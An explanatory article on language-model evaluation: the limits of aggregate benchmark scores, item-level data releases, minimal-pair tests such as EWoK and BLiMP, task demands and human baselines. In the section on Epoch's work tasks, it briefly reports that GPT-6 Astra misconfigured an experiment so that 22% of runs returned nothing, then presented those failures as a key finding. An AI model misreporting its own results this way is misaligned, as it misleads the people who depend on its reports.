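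The best evidence comes from image recognition. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, yet popular models rank in much the same order on both. Researchers also built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, they got the same ranking. Sühr and colleagues describe another check, in which Recht and others made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. The models' accuracy changed considerably, but their order stayed the same.

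This is a strong defence of totals because it holds even if a total doesn't measure intelligence or any other trait. A researcher choosing which of two designs to develop further needs to know only which one ranks higher.

However, the model designs in these comparisons were trained on the same data. Language model developers each use their own data, and outsiders rarely know what it contains. Hardt compares the result to an exam in which a weaker student has crammed more than a better one. Sühr and colleagues add that even for image models, other studies have found that accuracy on the original test was sometimes unrelated, or inversely related, to accuracy on a new one.

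One remedy is to give every language model the same preparation before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding some of its outputs. The method requires no separate set of training examples. GSM8K and MathQA both consist of mathematics problems, but models ranked quite differently on them before the preparation. The two rankings agreed much better afterward. Rankings on GSM8K and a variant of it agreed both before and after.

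Part of the original disagreement therefore came from how familiar each model was with the kind of task. This gives some support to Hardt's argument, but the evidence covers related sets of mathematics problems, not a move from mathematics to law. A developer who plans to train a model further can use the ranking taken after equal preparation, while someone who will use the model without further training may be better served by the ranking taken before that preparation.

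Hardt names a further limit for benchmarks that combine many tasks. When the total is an average of ranks, adding weak models can change the order of the best ones. For example, if model A beats model B on two out of three tasks, A has the better average rank. But if two weak models, C and D, are added, and they come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, B then has a better average rank than A.

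| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ranked against B only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| B, ranked against A only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A, with C and D included | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B, with C and D included | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

A leads until C and D join, and then B leads, although A's and B's answers are the same as before. An average of accuracies doesn't have this fault, because one model's accuracy doesn't depend on the others. The average does depend on how much weight each task gets, as with X and Y. Hardt concludes that the stable rankings of the ImageNet period don't extend to benchmarks that test language models on many tasks.

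### Tied on an index, 17 points apart at work

The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. In November 2026 the two top models on the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had almost the same score. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, compared these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, with people grading the results. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

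In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), each task, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, has a list of requirements, and the percentage score is the share that the output meets. Epoch would hand a task over to a model only at a score of 100%. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65% in that earlier round, in October.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 167 points to 164. A programmer who chose by the overall index would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

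Two models that did equally well at Epoch's work were a small gap apart on the index, while two that performed differently at the work had almost the same index score. Two pairs are too few to tell how often this happens, and the tasks come from a single organisation. Still, these results are a good reason not to choose between two leading models based on a difference of a point or two on an index.

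The work score is itself a total, and an output can meet most of its requirements yet be worthless because of one mistake. For example, when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch, it set the limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test. Hong and colleagues also removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. As when test publishers drop easy items, the average then leaves out something the models can do.

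Models rank in a different order on other work tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology. They chose fields where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable and left out others, such as real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Someone who wants help with research reports has more reason to consult Epoch's results, and neither total is much use to a programmer.

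### Publishing the result of every question

Readers could check for most of these problems if evaluators published more than the total. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes that evaluators release each question, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. Evaluators already have these records but usually discard them after computing the average. To show that the proposal is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions, though some of its datasets have results from only 11 models.

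With such records, a chemist could recompute the total with more weight on chemistry. Readers could also judge whether a small lead is due to chance. If two models are equally good and the questions are independent, the standard error of the difference in correct answers is roughly the square root of the number of questions on which exactly one model is right. For Phi and DeepSeek that is √2,158, or about 46, so Phi's lead of 14 could easily be due to chance. Had they disagreed on only 14 questions, with Phi right on all of them, the two totals could have been the same, but the standard error would be 3.7 and the lead would almost certainly be real.

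Item-level results can also show that a test doesn't measure what its makers intended. One example is a set of short deduction puzzles from a benchmark called bAbI. A typical puzzle states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the puzzles by which models solved them, the groups largely matched the answers. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" fell into one group and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" into another, while nearly all those with "mouse" or "cat" formed a third. Models therefore differ on this test partly because of which animal they tend to name, not just how well they deduce.

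The main objection is that published questions end up in training data. The researchers reply that evaluators can keep some questions private, restrict access or publish after a delay, and that open records make it easier to detect models that have seen a test. The reply is reasonable, though a delay only helps until the questions are published. Evaluators could also publish which numbered questions each model passed, along with each question's subject but not its text. This would be enough to calculate new weights and the standard error, but not to find a flaw like the one in the animal puzzles. The responses already exist, so the extra work for evaluators is mainly converting and checking their files, though someone still has to maintain the shared archive.

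Even complete records don't show what a total was supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences in *Measuring what Matters* to see how benchmark makers deal with construct validity. They warn that when a task is only weakly linked to the ability it is meant to represent, and nobody notices, researchers and policymakers draw conclusions the scores can't support. Their checklist is meant to help benchmark makers establish that link before anyone uses the score.

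Kearns describes two checks that psychologists have used since the 1950s. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and scores on tests of different abilities should correlate less (discriminant validity). MMLU's STEM score would have trouble passing the second check as a measure of scientific ability. Across the 1,000 models in the audit, STEM ability correlated 0.965 with ability in law, history and the other subjects, so a high STEM score mostly shows that a model is good at MMLU in general.

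## What does a fine-grained, tightly controlled test look like, and what has it found?

Some benchmark makers start from single concepts instead of school subjects. For *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,374 short items about things nearly everyone knows, such as where an object is relative to you after you turn. Exams for people leave such knowledge out. The researchers wanted to know whether models understand these concepts or have only learned which words tend to appear together.

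### One item from start to finish

An EWoK item has two contexts and two targets. A context describes a situation, and a target is a sentence that may or may not fit it. An item about left and right could have these contexts:

- The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left.
- The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right.

The targets also differ in one word:

- The piano is to the right of Ali.
- The piano is to the left of Ali.

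When Ali turns left, whatever was in front of Ali ends up on the right. The first and second targets therefore fit only the first and second contexts, respectively. Each sentence makes sense by itself, so a model has to use the context to tell the good combinations from the bad ones. A model that relies on simple word association, rating "left" as more likely after "left", will get this item wrong.

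Language models assign a probability to any piece of text that might come next. To score the item, an evaluator checks two conditions:

P(target 1 | context 1) > P(target 1 | context 2)

P(target 2 | context 2) > P(target 2 | context 1)

Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| Target | After "Ali turns left" | After "Ali turns right" |
|---|---|---|
| The piano is to the right of Ali | 0.006 | 0.004 |
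| The piano is to the left of Ali | 0.008 | 0.010 |

The evaluator compares the two numbers in each row, and the model passes both comparisons. The model gives the sentence with "left" a higher probability in both contexts, perhaps because that wording was more common in its training text. If the evaluator had compared the two numbers in the first column, the model would have failed, because 0.008 is more than 0.006. Comparing the same sentence in two contexts removes the advantage of common wording.

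A model that is guessing will pass half of the comparisons, but it will pass both comparisons in only a quarter of the items. Its score therefore depends on whether it must pass both comparisons to get credit for an item. A model that passes 80% of all comparisons may have passed both in anywhere from 60% to 80% of the items.

EWoK's items come from templates in which the researchers can change the people, objects and places. With 20 names and 20 objects, the piano template would yield 400 versions. If a model passes with a piano and fails with a wardrobe, its answer depends on something irrelevant. But all 400 versions test left and right in the same way. A test needs several templates for each concept before a good score is much evidence that a model understands the concept.

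### All 20 models scored below people

Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, and all of them did worse than people. The models' scores varied widely across the 11 domains. They were highest on social interactions, such as helping and deceiving, and on social properties, and lowest on physical and spatial relations.

This may be because people often write about who helped or deceived whom, but rarely write that turning left puts the piano on your right. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it.

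The study appeared in 2025 and covered no closed models, so it is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Later studies have used EWoK for other purposes. *Baby Scale* (March 2026) used it to test small models trained on the speech that individual children hear, after removing items with words outside the children's recordings. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (May 2026) used it to track what models learn at different stages of training. A test of basic knowledge suits both purposes better than an exam on which every small model would score near the guessing rate.

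### Subject and verb

Linguists used paired items like these before anyone tested world knowledge with them. In grammar, a minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one element, one of which breaks a rule. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

One well-known case is subject-verb agreement. In 2018, Marvin and Linzen found that language models passed between 94% and 100% of simple pairs such as "The dog is barking" and "The dog are barking". A model could get the same score without knowing the rule, by making the verb agree with the nearest noun. Other researchers therefore put a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The lawyer by the doctors is laughing", where the nearest noun is plural but the correct verb is singular. Models still succeeded on these sentences.

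The models might also have memorised which subjects go with which verbs. To exclude this, researchers tested them on nonsensical sentences that no model would have seen, such as "The lamp by the happiness smiles". Accuracy fell only slightly. The first result held in both checks, and because these excluded two specific shortcuts, they provide much better evidence for it than the original scores of 94% to 100% did.

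A reported failure needs the same scrutiny. *Running Cognitive Evaluations on Large Language Models* (Ivanova, 2023) describes an example. In 2022, Lakretz and others found that GPT-2 failed on sentences with two distracting nouns, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are…". GPT-3 also failed. But the people in the experiment received instructions, 40 practice sentences and feedback after every answer, while the models received only the sentences. When Lampinen gave another model a few example sentences first, that model did better than people.

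Current models already handle subject–verb agreement well, so *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (November 2026) includes it only as a control. If a model failed this control, the researchers would suspect their own procedure.

Other rules are harder, at least for models of moderate size. *BLiMPPI* (October 2026) tests words such as "ever" with 12,866 minimal pairs in 33 languages. English, for example, allows "Nobody has ever left" but not "Somebody has ever left". Gemma 3 27B did best, but Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 14 billion parameters did no better than tiny models trained on 100 megabytes of text. A total score over many kinds of task would have hidden this, since the larger models are far better at almost everything else.

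### Right answers for the wrong reason

The Winograd Schema Challenge, which Levesque and others proposed in 2012, tests everyday knowledge by asking what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small", "it" means the suitcase, but changing "small" to "large" makes "it" mean the trophy. By 2020, models got more than 90% of these puzzles right.

Ivanova describes how later findings undermined this success. More than 10% of the original items could be solved easily by word association. For example, connecting "racecar" with "fast" is enough to work out what was going so fast when the racecar zoomed by the school bus. Elazar and others then removed the first half of the sentences, leaving fragments such as "because it's too small". These fragments give no reason to prefer the trophy or the suitcase, but models still chose the expected answer more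 often than chance. They were partly responding to associations that the people who wrote the items had missed.

One kind of control condition removes information that a test taker should need, and another changes the situation so that the correct answer changes. In early 2023, Kosinski reported that a version of GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-olds at working out other people's false beliefs. In one story, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". A character reads the label, and the model has to say what the character believes is inside. A model could pass by learning that in such stories the character always believes the label.

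Ullman changed the stories so that this rule gave the wrong answer. For example, he made the bag transparent or had the character fill it. The model did far worse than chance. Kosinski added similar controls to a revised version, and the score fell from 90% to 35%. The newer GPT-4 scored 90% with the controls. But by then researchers had discussed the stories and controls in public for months, and OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the model had learned to reason about beliefs or just learned this test.

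Psychologists who study babies and animals have long needed such controls, because they can't ask their subjects how they reached an answer. The developmental psychologist Michael Frank recommends using their methods on language models and compares the problem to meeting an alien intelligence. Melanie Mitchell takes up this comparison in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a summary of a December 2025 talk. She gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping its hoof. An official study judged the horse's abilities genuine in 1904. Three years later, the psychologist Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading small changes in the questioner's expression to tell when to stop tapping.

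Such work can take many years. In 2007, researchers reported that babies prefer a puppet that helps another puppet up a hill to one that pushes it down. In 2012, a different group noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top only in the helping scenes, and found that babies tended to choose the puppet associated with the bouncing. The first team disputed this. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the experiment and found no clear preference for the helper. Mitchell considers this kind of exchange essential but rare in AI evaluation.

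Her own group tried another way to check how a model reached its answer. They gave OpenAI's o3 and two other models puzzles in which a rule turns one coloured grid into another, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time. The models did so about 70% of the time. In the other cases, the models' rules were wrong or relied on a pattern that the puzzle's author hadn't intended. The rule a person or model states may differ from whatever produced the answer, so it is only indirect evidence of the method.

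### When the format hides what a model knows

Controls mostly protect against overestimating a model, but a test can also underestimate it by requiring more than the ability under study. Psychologists call these extra requirements task demands. For example, a three-year-old may know where a toy is but fail the test because the question is too long.

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) distinguish task demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while turning the same sums into stories about shopping adds task demands.

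They tested 13 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and measured each ability in two ways. For grammar, they compared the probabilities the model gave to "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They also showed the model both sentences, once in each order, and asked it to pick the grammatical one by replying 1 or 2. Replying requires the same knowledge of grammar, but the model must also understand the question and match a sentence to its number. For word prediction, they measured the probability the model gave to the last word of a passage, then asked the model what word would come next.

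In two other tests, either the model wrote its own answer or the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed answers. In one question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat's price is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50.

Models did worse with the more demanding method on all four abilities. Hu and Frank call this difference the demand gap, and it was largest in models with few parameters or little training. Suppose a small and a large model score 80% and 90% when the evaluator compares probabilities, but 55% and 88% when they have to answer a question. Someone who used only the second method would conclude that the large model knows far more grammar, even though most of the 33-point difference would come from how well each model handles the question.

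The models in the study are old, but format still affects the scores of newer ones. *StateSight* (August 2026) tested two models on three tasks that required reconstructing a spatial arrangement from a picture. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 7.3% on the third task when it gave only the answer and 30.0% when it wrote out the steps. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse on all three tasks when it wrote out the steps. The scores with written steps are all multiples of 1/30, so there may have been only 30 items per task. Differences of a few points could therefore be chance, though Claude's much larger gain on the third task is less likely to be.

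Hu and Frank's argument for low task demands applies to claims about what a model knows, but claims about what it can do for a user call for the user's format. Users can't read a model's probabilities, so a model that assigns the right sentence a higher probability and then gives the wrong answer doesn't help them.

Task demands also complicate some controls. Mitchell and Lewis gave GPT models letter puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *pqrs* change to?" and then the same puzzles with a reordered alphabet. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. Mitchell concludes that people are better at making analogies in unfamiliar settings. But the new alphabet also requires a solver to look up which letter comes next, so part of the drop could come from the lookup. A further control could ask only for the next letter in the new alphabet.

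### The same items for people

Ivanova advises giving people exactly the items and instructions that models get, because researchers often assume, without testing, that people would do well. Her paper gives ten pieces of advice, and Georgia Tech's *How to evaluate the cognitive abilities of LLMs* (2025) notes that a later article in *Nature Human Behaviour* covers 14 considerations.

*GUI-Primitives* (August 2026) shows how much can depend on this. It tests whether a model can find the right element on a computer screen. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 31% to 32%, while human annotators scored 96.9%. But the people chose between two candidates, so guessing would have given them 50%, while the models had to point to the exact place on the screen. The paper says that the two tasks don't match. People surely find the task much easier, since 96.9% is far above guessing, but the 65-point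 gap doesn't measure how much easier.

Human answers can also reveal faulty items. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) reports that 20 people judged five pairs from each of the 67 grammatical patterns in BLiMP, an English grammar benchmark. The majority agreed with the expected answer on 96.4% of the pairs, while individual judgments agreed 88.6% of the time. A model that scored 92% would do better than a typical person but worse than the majority, so "human level" needs a definition even on a test this simple.

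StateSight's researchers collected answers from 30 people and sorted 60 items by how many people got them right.

| Items | Both models right | One model right | Both models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 easy for people | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 22 hard for people | 2 | 4 | 16 |

The other 19 items were in the middle. Both models missed about a quarter of the easy items and almost three-quarters of the hard ones, so an item's difficulty for people was a fair guide to its difficulty for these models. But there were five easy items that both models missed, whereas on the four exams that Li and colleagues studied, most models failed almost none of the questions that people found easiest. Five items are too few for a general conclusion, and these tasks involve pictures while most exam questions don't, but they are examples of failures that an exam can miss.

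### Tests of spatial knowledge in 2026

The models tested on EWoK were weakest on spatial and physical relations. In March 2026, *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* reported that GPT-5.2 scored 50% on a task that requires picturing objects mentally, compared with about 79% for people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study of the task, had scored 36%.

By November, a newer model did better than people on some spatial tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) includes questions about real scenes, such as which object is closer or how many objects are near something.

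| Questions about real scenes | People | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations, such as left or right | 87.2% | 89.5% | 94.2% |
| Thresholds, such as how many objects are near | 71.3% | 80.6% | 85.6% |

People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is approximate. On simulated scenes, people beat every model that had no special training for the task, although people also did badly on some questions, scoring only 25% when asked for the three closest objects. It would be wrong to say in late 2026 that leading models simply lack spatial knowledge.

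*CueClash* (2026), also from November, identifies a cause of the remaining errors. It tests models on relations between objects in a three-dimensional scene, such as whether one would fit inside another. A distant crate can look smaller in a picture than a nearby box that would fit inside it. A model that compares the objects' sizes in the picture will get this question wrong, but will get it right when the larger object also looks larger.

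The leading models scored between 76% and 86% overall. They did 18 to 37 percentage points better when the flat picture suggested the right answer than when it suggested the wrong one. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, scored about 81% overall, with a difference of 24 points. If the two kinds of item were equally common, it got about 93% right when the picture suggested the right answer and 69% when it suggested the wrong one. The difference came mainly from items that required comparing sizes at different distances or working out what lies behind an object.

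The researchers then gave the models the same scenes as a map from above or as a list of coordinates. The difference shrank to 4 to 6 points for the leading models, which can evidently reason about these relations when they have the positions. Their trouble is getting the positions from a picture. Five weaker models never exceeded 68%, even with the coordinates, so they have trouble with the relations themselves. A developer would need to improve vision in the leading models and reasoning in the weaker ones. Accuracy on the pictures alone would have shown only that some models were better than others.

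The leading models ran at a low reasoning setting and might do better at a higher one. Still, this is the clearest recent example of a controlled test showing something that a total score can't.

### What a perfect score is good for

A disadvantage of simple items is that strong models soon get nearly all of them right. On the November 2026 Kiswahili test by Lelièvre and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash tied for first with 132 of 135 questions correct (97.8%). Grok 4.5, listed twelfth, got 129, a difference too small to be a basis for choosing among these models.

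The same scores can support a claim of mastery. If a model gets all of n independent items right, its true failure rate is probably below about 3/n, since a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. A model that passes 300 out of 300 items on left and right probably fails fewer than 1% of such items. If a second model also gets 300, the same limit applies to both, and the test can't rank them. The calculation assumes that the items are a fair sample of the situations that matter and differ in substance from one another. A perfect score on 300 versions of the piano template would show only that the model can handle that template.

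Evaluators need harder items, such as those in Humanity's Last Exam, to rank models, but they need the simple ones to find out whether a model can be trusted with directions, and there they should hope for a score of 100%. A test on which a model scores 100% is also still useful for checking later versions, because a drop to 90% would be easy to see.

### Cost, leaks and hidden probabilities

Good items are hard to write in large numbers. Specialists wrote the original Winograd puzzles by hand, and there were fewer than 300. WinoGrande, a later set of the same kind, paid people online to write thousands and filtered them automatically. The resulting set contained typing errors and doubtful assumptions, such as that someone good at mathematics is probably a professor. BLiMP used templates to produce 1,000 pairs for each of 67 patterns. Its check with people covered 335 of those 67,000 pairs,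 or 0.5%, which can show that a template works in general but not that every pair does.

BLiMP-RO, a Romanian version of BLiMP, has only about ten handwritten pairs per construction. A model that guesses gets at least eight of ten pairs right about 5% of the time, so a set this small can reveal a gross failure but is poor for measuring an exact rate. Detailed tests therefore take more work per concept, and nobody can write one for everything a model might need to know.

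Published items also end up in training data, and the Winograd puzzles are now freely available online. Templates help because an evaluator can produce new versions after a model's training has ended. But Ivanova warns against relying on small changes. A model that has memorised the trophy puzzle will probably also solve it with "prize" in place of "trophy". Writing new situations is safer than swapping words, but it takes the work that templates save. Benchmarks made of exam questions also end up in training data, and they usually have no templates for producing new versions.

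For closed models, evaluators often can't get the probabilities that the standard scoring method needs. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a grammar test in Quebec French, left out closed models for this reason. Evaluators can instead ask such a model which sentence is better, but this adds task demands. If Hu and Frank's result extends to larger models, these demands affect the strongest models least, and those include most of the closed models that people want to test. The standard method also needs a correction when the sentences in a pair differ in length, because adding up the log probabilities of the words penalises longer sentences.

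Ivanova suggests using open models for scientific questions about what models can learn, since researchers can inspect their training data and be sure that nobody has changed the model between tests. Tests of closed models still matter for deciding what people can safely use them for.

### Rating the demands of existing questions

Evaluators can also get detailed results without writing new items. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate questions from existing benchmarks by how much they demand of a test taker. The scales cover abilities such as attention and verbal comprehension, several fields of knowledge, and things that can distort a score, such as how long a question is, how unusual it is and how hard it is to guess. The model GPT-4o assigns the ratings using written rubrics that define each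 level, and the researchers compared its ratings with people's.

A question might give a paragraph naming 14 countries and ask how many have a coast. Answering it takes a lot of attention, some knowledge of geography and very little reasoning. Once thousands of questions have been rated on demands like these, an evaluator can plot a model's success rate against the level of one demand. If the model passes 95% of questions at level 1, 85% at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 15% at level 4, its ability on that scale is about 3. The results for all the scales form a profile of the model.

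As in the C-test, a question's difficulty comes from its content, so a model's profile doesn't depend on which other models the evaluator has tested. Once someone has rated a new question, the profile can also help predict whether the model will answer it correctly.

The method finds patterns in questions that nobody designed as controlled tests. Questions that need more reasoning may also be longer or require rarer knowledge, and a fall in accuracy could come from any of these. The extra scales help to separate these causes, but less cleanly than two items that differ by one word. The scales also draw partly on theories of human abilities, and Zhou and colleagues accept that every such list of abilities reflects a culture. A model weakness that nobody thought to list, such as the flat-picture shortcut, will appear only as unexplained failures.

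### Do small artificial tasks say anything about useful work?

Users don't need a model to tell them where Ali's piano is, so a critic can fairly ask whether scores on such items predict anything users care about. In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025), Momentè, Suglia and colleagues compared general benchmarks such as MMLU, interactive games such as Taboo (one player describes a word for another to guess), and targeted tests of abilities such as working memory. The games separated models better than the benchmarks did. Scores on causal and logical reasoning tests correlated with both benchmark and game scores. Scores on tests of working memory and similar control functions, and of social and emotional skills, correlated more with game scores.

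This suggests that targeted tests measure something that question-and-answer benchmarks miss and that matters when a model interacts over several turns. As with other correlations across models, differences in model size may explain part of the pattern. Also, a model that does well at a game may not do well at a job.

The objection is weaker when the items come from a real task. GUI-Primitives tests whether a model can click the right button, which it has to do to operate a computer. If an agent keeps booking the wrong flight, its developer can use such a test to find out whether it misreads the screen or misunderstands the request. A customer choosing between two agents would learn more from having both book flights.
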